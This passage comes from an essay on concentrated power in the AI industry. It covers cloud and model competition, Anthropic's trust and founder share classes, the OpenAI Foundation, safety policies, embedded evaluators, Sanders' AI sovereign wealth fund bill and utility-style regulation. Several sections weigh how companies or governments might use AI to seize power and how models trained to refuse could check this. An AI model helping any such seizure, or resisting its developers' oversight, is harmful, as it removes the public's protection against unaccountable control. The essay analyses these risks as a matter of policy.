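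In *The AI Market Will Not Belong to Five Models*, Armilla distinguishes between running models and developing them. Open weights let many organisations run a model, but often only the original developer can afford to train its successor. Vipra and Korinek add that open models carry safety risks, because malicious people can use them too. Nobody can recall an open model once it is released, which makes it a dependable way to leave a provider but also lets criminals keep using it.

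An open-weight model also can't replace a network. The driver in the earlier example could run such a model on his laptop and still have no passengers, because they all use the app.

### Choosing a company without a say in its terms

Even strong competition may leave people subject to decisions they can't influence. Goldstein and Salib describe a possible world in 2045 with an economy of $672 trillion. The four leading AI companies each take in $10 trillion a year, but competition limits their profit to 1% of that. Goldstein and Salib still call these companies "immensely powerful". A company with a thin profit margin can decide what its customers may use its model for, and whom to cut off.

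Customers can punish a bad decision only if a rival offers something better. If every AI company sells employers software that watches their staff, switching to another company's software won't help a worker who objects to being watched. The customer is the employer, who has no reason to switch if they like the software. Competition could make the companies better at giving employers what they want.

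People who trust competition can reply that one company could offer different terms from the rest and attract dissatisfied customers. A customer who switches is sure to get different terms, whereas one vote almost never decides an election. This is a good reply for people who choose and pay for the service. For everyone else, Goldstein and Salib themselves support regulation and taxation. They want more public governance of AI companies' decisions that could harm society, for instance by permanently replacing human jobs.

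Competition also does less for people with little money. If most income goes to the owners of capital, everyone else could still choose between companies, but those companies might gain little from serving them.

### Rivals that rent from the same owners

Goldstein and Salib limit their argument to AI models. They accept that the markets for chips and cloud computing look more concentrated, and that a company with market power there could capture the gains from AI. They take no position on whether this concentration will last, since Google, AMD and Intel are trying to compete with Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips.

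As Barnett explains, earlier economists associated with the University of Chicago argued that a company with a monopoly at one layer of such a supply chain can already take the full monopoly profit there, so it usually gains nothing by monopolising the next layer. They concluded that regulators shouldn't worry much when a company expands into neighbouring markets. But if they are right, competition in the next layer doesn't protect customers much either.

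Suppose a business would pay up to $100 a month for an AI service. The computing costs $20 to supply, and model developers compete so hard that they add only $5. If cloud companies also compete, the service would cost about $25. If one cloud company owned all the computing power, it could charge developers $95, and the business would pay $100 no matter how many models it could choose from.

Barnett names Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle as the main cloud suppliers, and thinks their deals with AI developers help competition by paying for models that nobody else would fund. AI Now Institute's *Heads I Win, Tails You Lose* is more critical of the best-known deal, in which Microsoft funded OpenAI but locked it into spending billions of dollars on cloud services and sharing its future revenue. Barnett's best evidence against this is that OpenAI later loosened the arrangement. Microsoft lost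 its position as exclusive cloud supplier in January 2025 and its right of first refusal in October, and OpenAI signed deals with Google, Oracle and the cloud company CoreWeave.

That is evidence that a successful developer can bargain with a cloud company, though a small one with fewer alternatives may not be able to. OpenAI also now rents computing power from Google, one of its main competitors, so their rivalry in models depends partly on Google's willingness to supply OpenAI.

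### Why government control might be worse

The second argument begins with two differences between companies and governments: people can leave a company more easily than a country, and companies can't imprison them. Competition also divides power among several owners, and a government that controlled all their companies would concentrate that power again.

Licensing, which would require developers to get official permission to train or release powerful models, could favour large companies. A licence that costs $50 million in tests and paperwork is a minor expense for a company with $10 billion in revenue, but it takes half the revenue of one with $100 million. Rules that made developers responsible for everything people later did with their models could also make it impossible to publish open weights. Vipra and Korinek, who favour regulation, warned that leading companies might lobby to keep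 newcomers out.

Economists call it regulatory capture when an agency comes to serve the companies it is supposed to regulate. The agency may rely on them for information, or its officials may hope to work for them later. 80,000 Hours gives a fictional example in which fear of China leads the US government to put all AI development under a council of officials and executives. The leading company gets three of the nine seats and provides the council's AI advisers. When the president proposes blocking that company's merger, the council's economic models predict disaster, and he drops the idea. The company has come close to controlling the government through the council that was meant to oversee it.

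A government that owned shares in AI companies would have a financial reason to be lenient. In 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill that would put half the stock of the largest AI companies into a public fund. *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from his office, describes how an independent commission would use the voting shares to block decisions that hurt the public.

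In *Bernie Sanders' AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good*, Nathan Sanders and Schneier (2026) share the senator's goals but think his plan could backfire. They argue that if Nvidia's growth from $5 trillion to $10 trillion also doubled the value of the public's stake, the fund's managers would promote chip sales as eagerly as any private investor. They point to Norway, whose public fund owns large stakes in oil companies but doesn't seem to have made them greener. In their view, dependence on those companies has held the Norwegian government back from acting on climate change. They would rather tax AI companies and have governments build public models to compete with private ones.

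R Street opposes the bill in *The Sanders AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act Is a Death Sentence*. It expects presidents to push companies for higher payouts before elections, since the fund would pay dividends to voters. It also expects investors to assume that the government would rescue companies it partly owned, which would encourage those companies to take bigger risks. The bill's sponsor rules out bailouts, but the US government has repeatedly rescued enterprises it sponsored despite disclaiming responsibility for their debts.

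The American Action Forum, in *An End to AI Competition?*, worries that suppliers would start to ask who has the best relationship with the White House instead of who has the best product. It also objects that government representatives with the same instructions would sit on the boards of competing companies. US law generally forbids one person to be a director of two competitors, because a shared director makes it easier for the companies to coordinate.

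These critics disagree about how the conflict of interest would sway the government. Sanders and Schneier fear that it would care too much about profit, while the American Action Forum fears that it would put politics ahead of business. Under the bill, the government's directors would have to pursue public goals even at the company's expense, so the American Action Forum's prediction may be more accurate at first. But once a government had promised voters regular payments, it could become as reluctant to restrain the companies as Sanders and Schneier expect. This resembles the dependence on AI revenue that Drago and Laine warn about.

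### A government that no longer needs its staff

The most serious version of this argument is that a head of government could use AI to replace the officials and soldiers who might refuse an illegal order. Someone else would then have to stop the order. Forethought warns in *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* that the existing checks are weak. Legislatures often lack the access and expertise to see how the executive uses its AI systems. The companies that supply the systems may not see it either, because government contracts often require them to keep no data.

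80,000 Hours warns that more government oversight of AI companies could make it harder for the companies to seize power but easier for officials to do so. A government that could inspect every model and order changes to it would be well placed to make the models loyal to its leader. A separate company can at least argue with a government about how its models are used, as Anthropic has with the US Defense Department.

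However, a government can automate its staff's work without regulating AI companies. It can buy their systems, which competition would make cheaper. If one company refused to supply software for an unlawful purpose, a rival might accept the contract. The danger of automated government is therefore a strong reason to put checks on governments, but a much weaker reason to leave companies unchecked.

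Competition also depends on government. *Promoting AI Innovation Through Competition* (Corrigan, 2025) argues that policymakers will have to foster a competitive AI market. *From open internet to open intelligence* (Brookings, 2026) notes that today's largest technology companies grew on the open internet and then built closed systems on top of it. Barnett himself accepts that Microsoft may have harmed competition in the 1990s by giving away a browser with Windows and making deals that kept its rival Netscape from reaching users. The US government had to sue Microsoft to challenge this.

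Barnett would reply that courts can punish such conduct after someone proves it, which is very different from letting officials decide in advance how a new industry should develop. The difference is real, because a general law gives officials less discretion than a licence or a seat on the board, and companies can defend themselves in court. But proof can come too late, as it did for Netscape, which didn't survive as an independent company.

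Governments could reduce this risk without putting officials in charge of the companies. 80,000 Hours favours making companies disclose what their models can do. It also favours giving several trusted bodies, such as Congress and independent auditors, access to the most capable models when those aren't safe to release widely. Forethought wants legislatures to have better tools for overseeing an automated executive. An official who wanted to misuse a model would then have to hide the misuse from people who didn't work for him.

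## The view that companies can bind themselves

Some AI companies have tried to limit their own power through unusual share structures, published promises and restrictions trained into their models. A company can do this without waiting for a law or giving officials control over its technology. But leaders who mean well today may change their minds or be replaced.

### What a promise is worth

Economists call this a commitment problem. A promise is credible if its maker would lose more by breaking it than by keeping it.

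Suppose the firm in the driver example promises never to worsen his terms by more than 10 a day, and breaking the promise would cost it 20 a day in lost reputation. Before automation, the firm could take at most 15 a day from him, so breaking the promise would gain it 5 and cost it 20. After automation, it could take 85, so breaking the promise would gain it 75 and still cost 20. Even if the managers are as decent as before, the firm would now forgo 55 a day by keeping its promise.

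The standard historical example comes from *Constitutions and Commitment* (North and Weingast, 1989). English kings in the early 17th century forced wealthy subjects to lend them money, often repaid it late or not at all, and dismissed judges who obstructed them. After the revolution of 1688, the Crown needed Parliament's consent to raise taxes and could no longer remove judges at will. Lenders became much more willing to lend, and government debt rose from about £1 million in 1688 to almost £17 million in 1697. North and Weingast argue that rulers can become trustworthy either by building a record of responsible behaviour or by accepting rules that prevent them from breaking promises, and that a good record is rarely enough. Other economic historians doubt that the new constitution explains so much of the change, partly because interest rates on the debt stayed high for decades.

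Parliament had a motive to enforce the bargain because its members came largely from the class whose money the king had been taking. Guardians appointed by a company may not have a similar motive to enforce its commitments. For any such commitment, it helps to ask who can amend it, who would see a breach, and who could enforce it.

### The public benefit corporation

A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose directors must consider more than profit. Anthropic is one, and it kept this form when it listed on the Nasdaq in November 2026. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before the listing, its directors must balance stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people its conduct materially affects, and the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit.

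The law doesn't set how much weight each of these should get. A board can say it balanced them whether it delays a model for safety or releases it early to pay for safety research. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, expects the real test to come when public benefit gets expensive, according to HeadTopics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust*.

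The form protects directors from investors who might otherwise sue them for giving up profit, but it gives the public much less protection. In Delaware, where Anthropic is incorporated, only stockholders can sue directors for failing to balance these interests, and in a listed company they need to hold 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. At Anthropic's offer price of $83, that is about 24,000 shares. Someone who loses her job to Anthropic's model, Claude, can't bring such a case unless she also owns enough stock. Judges also defer to directors who informed themselves and had no conflict of interest. If the board proposes giving up the form, a majority of the voting power can approve it, unless the company's charter requires more.

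### Anthropic's trust and its founders

Anthropic added a second device, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the directors who do the balancing. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes five trustees with backgrounds in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise, and arrangements meant to keep them free of any financial interest in the company. When Anthropic announced a new trustee, it explained that existing trustees choose new ones in consultation with the company.

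The trust's formal power has grown. Under the original design, it would first elect one of five directors and eventually three (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, 2023). It now elects four of seven (The Tech Portal, *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since*, 2026). In April 2026, it used this power to appoint Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis. But the trust has no authority over strategy or daily management (Popular AI, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*, 2026). The trustees could replace the chief executive, Dario Amodei, only through directors who agreed with them.

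The founders have their own source of control. Anthropic has five classes of shares, and the public can buy only one of them.

| Class | Who holds it | Voting power | Share in profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and others | One vote per share; together 49.9% of general votes | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners, such as Google and Amazon | Almost none | Yes |
| T | The trust | Elects a majority of the directors | No |
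| F | A company that the seven founders own | 50.1% of general votes, including those for the other directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Votes on a few specified matters | No |

According to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, each founder still with Anthropic has one vote on how to use the Class F share, so a majority of four can decide most questions that go to stockholders. The founders own only about a tenth of the company, and issuing more shares to the public would reduce that stake but not the Class F share's 50.1% of the vote. If the founders can't reach a majority, the Class F votes generally follow how the Class A holders voted.

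The trust also fills only three of its four board seats on its own. It nominates the fourth director, but HeadTopics reports that nobody can appoint or remove that person without the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders will probably control. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and Dario Amodei's sister, sits on the committee. The founders' votes normally decide the remaining three seats. In a serious quarrel, each side could therefore block the other's choice of the seventh director, and neither would have a majority without the other's agreement.

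*Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) reports that one of the trust's seats was vacant in early October, and that the chief executive could usually break a tie on the board. The vacancy could matter a great deal, because if the tie-break rule survived the listing, a deadlock would favour the person the trust is most likely to want to restrain.

It is harder to find out who can change the trust itself. An earlier critique, *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, warned that stockholders could apparently overrule or abolish it under terms that Anthropic hadn't published. In early October 2026, loops reported that the trust agreement still wasn't public. The critic thezvi, who read the later stock-market filing closely for *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded that the founders and employees can together overrule the trust. The employees' votes depend almost entirely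 on how many shares they have pledged to charity.

This is a real obstacle for a hostile investor or a founder acting alone, but a weak one for founders whose staff agree with them, as is usual at a company that hires people who share its outlook. The number of voting employees could also shrink. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees in September 2026, and thezvi describes its core business plan as using AI to build better AI. If that plan succeeds, the founders would presumably have fewer employees to persuade.

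Anthropic has also planned for its founders' departure. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that once most of them have left, the Class F share will disappear and directors will serve staggered three-year terms. An investor seeking control would then need years to replace the directors whom ordinary stockholders elect. Even if someone with no interest in the mission acquired the trust's share, the directors would still have to follow the charter's public purpose. thezvi expects the trust to be running Anthropic by the time most founders have left, though he thinks it is better suited to good corporate governance than to AI safety.

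Anthropic has made much firmer promises to its suppliers. The Tech Portal puts Anthropic's purchase and lease commitments at about $895.4 billion, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, which equals 13 years of revenue at its third-quarter pace. Most of the cloud contracts are noncancelable, and the suppliers can sue if Anthropic doesn't pay. If the board stopped selling a dangerous model for a year, the company would still owe $69.8 billion that year. It had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, so it could afford one such year, but perhaps not two.

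### Founders without a trust

Extra votes for founders are common in technology companies. At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg holds most of a class of shares that carry ten votes each, while ordinary shares carry one. If x is the fraction of all shares that carry ten votes, their holders have a majority when:

10x > 1 − x

This is true when x is greater than one eleventh, so a founder can control such a company with just over 9% of its shares. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*, SpaceX's listing in June 2026 also concentrated power with its founder, Elon Musk, whereas Anthropic's plan spreads it across seven people.

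Shares like these make it easier for a founder to keep or break a promise against investors' wishes. Zuckerberg can outvote everyone else at Meta, and no trust picks part of its board. Meta spent years resisting shareholders who raised concerns about children's safety at its annual meetings, and in August 2026 it agreed to pay up to $18 billion over those concerns. Outside investors are a poor substitute for the public, since many of them would trade safety for profit. They can still put a safety concern to a vote, but they can't win when the founder holds a majority of the votes.

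Anthropic's founders have promised to give away 80% of their wealth, which weakens their financial motive to misuse their votes. The promise doesn't weaken other motives, such as wanting to win or believing that nobody else can be trusted with the technology. The founders also acquired these votes recently. The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO* reported in September 2026 that Anthropic was asking shareholders to approve them.

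### The OpenAI Foundation

OpenAI put a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, in charge of the company. Since a reorganisation in October 2025, a public benefit corporation called OpenAI Group has run the business, and the Foundation can appoint and remove its directors. The Foundation received about 26% of the company's shares, but its control comes from the right to choose directors, so selling new shares doesn't by itself weaken that control.

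The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who oversee charities in those states, set conditions before allowing the reorganisation. On questions of safety and security, the company's directors may consider only its mission, not stockholders' profits. This is stricter than the balancing that Anthropic's directors do. A safety committee of the Foundation can also order the company to hold back a model, even if the company's own policy would allow the release.

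These terms are easier to enforce than Anthropic's trust, because public officials are parties to them and have legal powers over charities. But breaches may be hard to detect. When the reorganisation took effect, every director of the Foundation except the chair of the safety committee also sat on the company's board. OpenAI agreed that within a year at least two Foundation directors would not sit on both. Even then, most of the directors responsible for catching the company's mistakes would have helped to make them.

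### Safety policies and embedded evaluators

Companies use trusts and foundations to decide who is in charge, and safety policies to set out what those people will do. In Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, for example, the companies describe dangerous capabilities to test for, such as helping someone build a biological weapon, and the safeguards they intend to have in place if a model has them. The current version of Anthropic's policy, in force since February 2026, relies heavily on published plans for safety work and regular reports on risk.

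A company can usually rewrite its own policy. Semafor reported that Anthropic's February revision, for example, dropped an earlier promise to pause development if safeguards fell behind. Outsiders would notice a change to the published text, but they would be much less likely to notice that a company had run a test carelessly or read an ambiguous result in its own favour. Publishing a policy does make it harder to break, because employees and journalists can quote it, and California can fine a large developer that doesn't follow its own published framework.

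Embedded evaluators are outside experts who examine models and safety work from inside a company. They are supposed to help outsiders see what the company is doing, since they depend less on what it chooses to publish. Amodei called for them in a September 2026 essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", and committed Anthropic to having them. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged to match this commitment, according to the news agency ANI.

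The essay also urged the industry to slow down. *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* (Moran, 2026) quotes Amodei's view that an extra year or two could "greatly reduce the risk that something goes seriously wrong". But thezvi reads the filing to mean that Anthropic will not slow down alone, because it expects to lose to its rivals if it doesn't keep using AI to improve AI. The evaluators are the part of the plan a company can adopt without falling far behind.

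How much evaluators achieve will depend on their contracts. An evaluator can do little about a breach if the company can dismiss them or if they need its permission to publish. An evaluator who may go straight to the trustees, a regulator or the press is more useful, because any of those could then act. Audits required by law have the further advantage that the company can't cancel them.

### What Amodei says about companies like his

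Amodei doesn't claim that good intentions are enough. When an interviewer on *60 Minutes* asked him in 2025 who had elected him and Altman, he said that no one had and that he was deeply uncomfortable with a few companies and a few people making these decisions. In his essay *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), he lists AI companies, after the Chinese government and other states, among the groups that might use AI to seize power, which he admits is awkward for the head of an AI company to say. The companies own large data centres, know best how to use their models, and in some cases could influence the opinions of many millions of users.

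He also doubts that ordinary corporate governance is adequate. He suggests that companies publicly commit not to stockpile military equipment privately, not to let one person use huge amounts of computing power without accountability, and not to use their products to spread propaganda in their own favor. Like Drago and Laine, he worries that democracy depends partly on the economy needing the population.

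These statements are unusually frank, and critics can hold him to them. He also has one of seven votes over a share that outvotes every public investor.

### Building the check into the AI

Companies have always had one informal check that no charter mentions, which is that their staff can refuse an order or tell someone about it. Suppose a scheme needs 100 employees, and each has only a 2% chance of refusing or reporting it. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one does so is:

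1 − 0.98^100 ≈ 87%

If 100 copies of one AI model replaced these workers, the copies would tend to reach the same decision. If the model had a 2% chance of objecting, the chance that any copy objects could therefore be close to 2%. But if the developer trained the model to refuse reliably, every copy would refuse, and the scheme would have no staff.

Anthropic has tried to bind itself through the constitution it published in January 2026, which describes how it wants Claude to think and behave and which it uses in training. Anyone seizing power used to need many people's help, and Anthropic wants Claude to think of itself as one of those many hands. Claude should refuse to help concentrate power illegitimately, even if Anthropic asks. To judge legitimacy, Claude should consider whether someone is gaining power through a fair process or through fraud and coercion, whether courts or elections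 can still hold that person to account, and whether the person is acting openly. Anthropic also lists helping anyone seize extreme and illegitimate control over society among the few things Claude should never do, whatever the argument.

In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe and colleagues (2025) propose a different standard, under which developers would design AI agents to refuse to break important laws. They think the law should treat such agents as having legal duties, though not necessarily rights. They worry about "AI henchmen", agents that are loyal to whoever directs them and will break the law on that person's behalf, and they are most concerned about agents that work for governments.

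If the standard is the law, legislatures and courts decide what a model will resist, rather than the company that built it. But people who are gaining power can often change the law or find abuses that it doesn't yet prohibit. Anthropic's standard covers such cases because Claude is supposed to consider legitimacy as well as legality, but this leaves a private company to define legitimacy for a model that many governments and businesses use. It might be sensible to make obedience to the law the minimum and keep the additional refusals for flagrant cases, in which people with very different politics would agree that someone was staging a coup.

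Both approaches share the weakness that a developer can retrain its model. Anthropic's constitution even asks Claude not to undermine the company's ability to correct or retrain it. This is reasonable, because a model with mistaken values might otherwise resist having them fixed. But it means that Claude could refuse an order from Anthropic and then, without resisting, be retrained to obey it some weeks later. The constitution also covers only Anthropic's widely offered general-purpose models, and the company acknowledges that it trains some specialised models to which the document doesn't fully apply.

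An employee who learns of a crime can go to the police, but for now Anthropic wants Claude to rule out reporting wrongdoing to outsiders without authorisation. The company doesn't yet trust Claude's judgement enough, and a model that reported people to the police by mistake would do real damage. So if Claude refused to take part in a scheme, the public might never hear of it, and the people behind it could try again with a different model.

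Someone other than the developer would therefore have to check which models the company runs internally and how it trained them. Embedded evaluators could do some of this, for instance by testing whether an internal model refuses the same orders as the public one. They would need to be able to repeat the tests after each round of training, since a model that passed in March may not be the one the company is using in June.

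## The view that public rules or public ownership are needed

Evaluators embedded in a company can stay only as long as the company lets them. People who hold this view think the law should require companies to give evaluators access, and should regulate the terms on which companies supply essential goods and services. Some also want the public to own part of the companies.

### Private businesses with public duties

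American reformers faced a similar problem in the late 19th century, when many farmers had only one railway that could carry their grain. Their answer was the public utility, a business that has to serve everyone at fair prices. In *The New Utilities* (2018), the legal scholar K. Sabeel Rahman argued for reviving this idea for services that get cheaper to provide as they grow, that many other activities depend on, and whose users are easy to exploit. A government could keep such a service separate from its owner's other businesses, impose obligations on it, or offer a basic public version. AI models could meet those three conditions even if Goldstein and Salib are right that several developers can survive.

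The economist Mordecai Kurz worries more about politics. In *Private Power and Democracy's Decline* (2026), he argues that technology gives its owners market power, which becomes political power unless governments act to prevent it.

In *Artificial Power* (2025), the AI Now Institute argues that people should spend less time asking whether ChatGPT is useful and more asking whether OpenAI's unaccountable power is good for society. Employers, banks and government agencies often use AI on people who can't opt out or get a mistake corrected. The institute also claimed that no profitable uses of AI were even on the horizon. That looks less plausible now that Anthropic's revenue is running at nearly $70 billion a year, but commercial success makes the worry about power more pressing.

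Antitrust law already lets governments and competitors sue companies that abuse a dominant position. The law professors Narechania and Sitaraman argue in *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that this is too slow and too narrow. In one case, internet providers complained that AT&T charged them a high wholesale price for its lines while selling its own service cheaply. The Supreme Court rejected the complaint because AT&T had no duty to deal with them. Companies may also hesitate to sue a supplier they depend on. Narechania and Sitaraman therefore want rules that apply before anyone has proved harm.

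### Making it easier to leave

Suppose a business gets 100 a day from its AI provider and could get 60 from the best alternative, but switching would cost it 20. Leaving is then worth 40, so, as in the driver's case, the provider can take 60 before the business leaves. The invented figures below show how different rules might change this amount.

| | Best alternative | Cost of switching | What the provider could take |
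|---|---|---|---|
| No rules | 60 | 20 | 60 |
| Data portability | 60 | 5 | 45 |
| Interoperability or structural separation | 80 | 20 | 40 |
| Portability and interoperability | 80 | 5 | 25 |
| A public service | 70 | 20 | 50 |
| Price regulation | 60 | 20 | 60, but the law allows only 15 |

Data portability is the right to move your records to another company in a form it can use. Narechania and Sitaraman give the example of rules that let people keep their phone numbers when they change phone companies. Cloud companies often charge customers to move data out. The European Union's Data Act is due to end these charges in January 2027. Portability helps less when the cost of switching comes from retraining staff.

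Interoperability means that competing systems work together. Regulators made phone companies connect their networks so that customers of one company could call customers of another, which meant no company could win customers just by being the largest. If ride apps had to pass ride requests to one another, a driver could join a small app and still find passengers.

Narechania and Sitaraman suggest a common application programming interface (API) for AI models, the connection through which one company's software uses another's. A business could then switch from an OpenAI model to a Google one without rebuilding its product. They also suggest making competitors use federated learning, in which each company trains a shared model on data that stays on its own computers. Each company would then benefit from the others' user data. But if user data no longer contributes much to progress, as Goldstein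 and Salib think, the companies would gain little from this.

Structural separation would bar a company that controls one layer from owning businesses that depend on it. Under the Hepburn Act of 1906, for example, American railways couldn't carry most goods they had a stake in, because a railway that owned a coal mine had a reason to treat competing mines badly. Narechania and Sitaraman would most like to separate cloud computing from the models and applications that run on it. Google would have to choose between renting out computing power and developing models, and OpenAI would no longer rent from one of its main competitors. Regulators can enforce this fairly easily, since it is usually clear whether a company owns a forbidden business.

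Separation could also make computing power more expensive, because companies that design chips and data centres together may get more of it for their money. Narechania and Sitaraman accept that it is hard to tell how much of this argument is true and how much is self-serving. They would leave chips and cloud computing together for now, under lighter rules. Separation would also stop cloud companies from funding developers, and Barnett argues that this funding paid for models that nobody else would have financed. Anthropic's stock-market listing suggests that an established developer can now raise money elsewhere, but a new one may struggle to.

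### Limiting what an owner may do

A non-discrimination duty lets a company own several layers but requires it to serve all customers, including its own businesses, on equal terms. Railways and telephone companies had to publish their prices and charge everyone the same. Narechania and Sitaraman would consider similar duties for makers of scarce chips, cloud companies and model developers.

These duties are harder to enforce than separation. A developer could charge everyone the same price but give its own application early access to the next model, and the businesses best placed to notice might be afraid to complain. A duty of equal treatment also doesn't stop a company from treating everyone badly. The cloud monopolist in the earlier example could charge every model developer the same $95.

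Price regulation deals with this directly. A regulator usually lets the company cover its costs and earn a reasonable return on its investment. At 8%, a company earns $800 million a year on a $10 billion data centre and $1.2 billion on a $15 billion one, so it has a reason to build the more expensive one. A regulator can instead cap the price for several years and let the company keep whatever it saves, but the regulator then has to guess how quickly costs will fall. This is especially difficult for AI, where a better model can arrive within months at a fraction of its predecessor's cost.

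A duty to serve everyone could also remove a useful check, because AI companies sometimes need to turn away customers, such as those who want help with a cyberattack. The law would have to list acceptable grounds for refusal. These should probably include a customer's plan to break the law, even when the customer is a government.

These duties work only as long as someone enforces them. In the table, the provider can take 60 under price regulation if the regulator stops enforcing it, whereas a business with a good alternative can protect itself.

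### A public service to fall back on

A public option is a service that the government provides alongside private ones. Narechania and Sitaraman want one for cloud computing. It could limit what private companies charge and give researchers computing power for projects that don't interest those companies. They point to a supercomputer that Japan planned for AI companies to use.

A service that runs on the private companies' machines wouldn't provide the same protection. The US National Science Foundation has proposed a National AI Research Resource, which would give researchers access to computing power and data. Narechania and Sitaraman warn that it could end up buying much of this from the large cloud companies. Researchers might pay less, but they would still depend on the same suppliers. California's 2025 AI safety law also provides for a public computing cluster, called CalCompute, but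 building it depends on later funding.

Matching the best private models would be extremely expensive, as Anthropic's commitments to its suppliers suggest. But a public service can be useful without being the best. In the table, one worth 70 reduces what the provider can take from 60 to 50. The service does have to be large enough, because if it has room for only 2% of a provider's customers, the rest can't credibly threaten to leave for it.

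Narechania and Sitaraman also suggest cooperatives, companies that their users own and control. For instance, universities, nonprofits and governments could jointly own a cloud for research. A cooperative has little reason to overcharge its users, since any profit goes back to them.

All these measures mainly help people who still have something to buy or sell. They would do little for a driver replaced by self-driving cars, because the firm would no longer be offering him any terms. People who want public ownership hope to give him a claim on the firm that doesn't depend on his work.

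### The Sanders bill

Senator Sanders introduced the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (2026) on June 18. It covers companies with more than $200 million a year in gross receipts from AI businesses. These businesses include AI data centres, the chips and equipment that go into them, advanced robotics, and models whose training took at least 10^25 calculations.

Under the U.S. Senate bill, each company would have to issue enough new shares for the Treasury to own half of it. A company with 100 shares would issue another 100, and someone who had owned 10% would then own 5%. The company would pay no cash. Senator Bernie Sanders' office calls this a one-time tax, but the company would also have to match any shares it issued later, including those it gave to employees, with new shares for the Treasury. If it handed over too few shares, the penalty would raise the public's stake to 60%.

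The Treasury would get half of every class of shares. A founder with 60% of the votes would be left with 30%. At Anthropic, the government would presumably get half the votes that now belong to the founders and the trust. With exactly half the votes, the government could block any proposal that needed a majority. It couldn't pass one if everyone else voted against it, but many shareholders don't vote. If 80% of the other votes were cast, the government would have 50 of every 90 votes cast, or 56%.

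AI companies would also have 90 days to separate from other businesses. This differs from the separation that Narechania and Sitaraman want, because chips, data centres and models all count as AI businesses, and one company could still own all three. Google would have to part with its AI business, but that business could keep renting computing power to its rivals.

A commission of seven people would cast the votes and choose the government's directors. The president would appoint them, with the Senate's consent, from lists drawn up by the Senate majority leader and the Speaker of the House. No more than four could belong to the same party. Members couldn't own AI stock, and for five years after leaving they couldn't work for an AI company. Their goals would be worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency.

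### Dividends and votes

The senator's office expects the fund to be worth $7 trillion. The bill would let Congress spend 5% of the fund's value each year, less running costs, which comes to about $350 billion, or roughly $1,000 per person. But Congress would have to approve the spending every year, and it could use the money for health care, education or housing instead of payments to individuals.

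These payments couldn't require the fund to sell shares, so the money would have to come from dividends. Because the fund would own only half of each company, the companies would have to pay out $700 billion for the public to receive $350 billion. According to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026), Sanders acknowledged that many AI companies weren't yet profitable. He cites Alaska, which has long paid its residents a dividend from a fund built on oil revenue. By the bill's figures, that dividend fell from $3,284 in 2022 to $1,000 in 2025.

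A dividend gives people income but no say in decisions. Like a basic income, it would leave the firm able to worsen the driver's terms as much as before. The votes could change that, because the government's directors could oppose a pay cut. They could put the commission's goals ahead of profit, and shareholders couldn't sue them for it. Roll Call quotes Sanders as wanting the public to have "the ability to stand up and say no".

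Other proposals for public ownership separate income from control. Sam Altman has suggested that each leading AI company give the government 5% of its shares, according to a Financial Times report cited in Moon's (2026) *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*. The US government already owns stakes in 41 companies, by the count of the Cato Institute, a think tank that favours free markets. CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses* lists among them 10% of the chipmaker Intel and a "golden share" in US Steel.

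| Arrangement | Income | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Sanders bill | Half of any dividends | Half the votes, and seats on the board |
| Altman's proposal | 5% of any dividends | A small minority of the votes at most |
| Stake in Intel | About 10% of any dividends | Very little, since the government agreed to vote with Intel's board on most matters |
| Golden share in US Steel | None | A veto over some decisions, such as moving the headquarters |

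As with a golden share, a government could probably get a veto without owning half a company. It might claim the right to stop an AI company from cutting off an essential service, and raise money separately through taxes. It would then have less of the financial interest in the company's success that worried Sanders and Schneier.

But the public wouldn't cast these votes directly. The driver could vote for a senator, who would help choose a majority leader, who would draw up a list from which the president would pick a commissioner. But the commissioners would have to publish how they used their votes at least every three months, so the driver could find out what they had done on his behalf.

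### Bargaining over data

People also have information that AI companies want for training models, but one person alone has almost no leverage. Suppose the work of 10,000 journalists adds $100 million to a model's value. If one journalist withdraws her articles, the developer loses very little because others have covered the same events, but if all 10,000 withdraw together, it loses the full $100 million.

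Vincent, Prewitt and Li (2025), in *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration*, therefore want journalists, researchers and artists to negotiate as groups, which follows Emerson's remedy that weaker parties combine. The groups would need tools to control access to their work and estimate how much it adds to a model. The paper also calls for laws to support trusted organisations that could bargain for their members.

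US law makes this difficult. Employees can bargain through a union, but independent writers who agree on a price risk breaking antitrust law. Developers also may not need writers' permission to train on their work. In 2025, a federal judge ruled that Anthropic could train on books it had bought, but could not keep a library of pirated ones. Anthropic then agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion. The authors' leverage came from the piracy and may not extend to a developer that buys its books.

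The leverage might also disappear as developers rely less on human writing, so a group would do best to bargain early and ask for a lasting share of revenue. The driver's trips, for instance, might help train the self-driving car that later replaces him. He and his colleagues could demand payment for that data while the firm still needed it, but once the car worked, they would have little left to withhold.

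### Public bodies with a say in decisions

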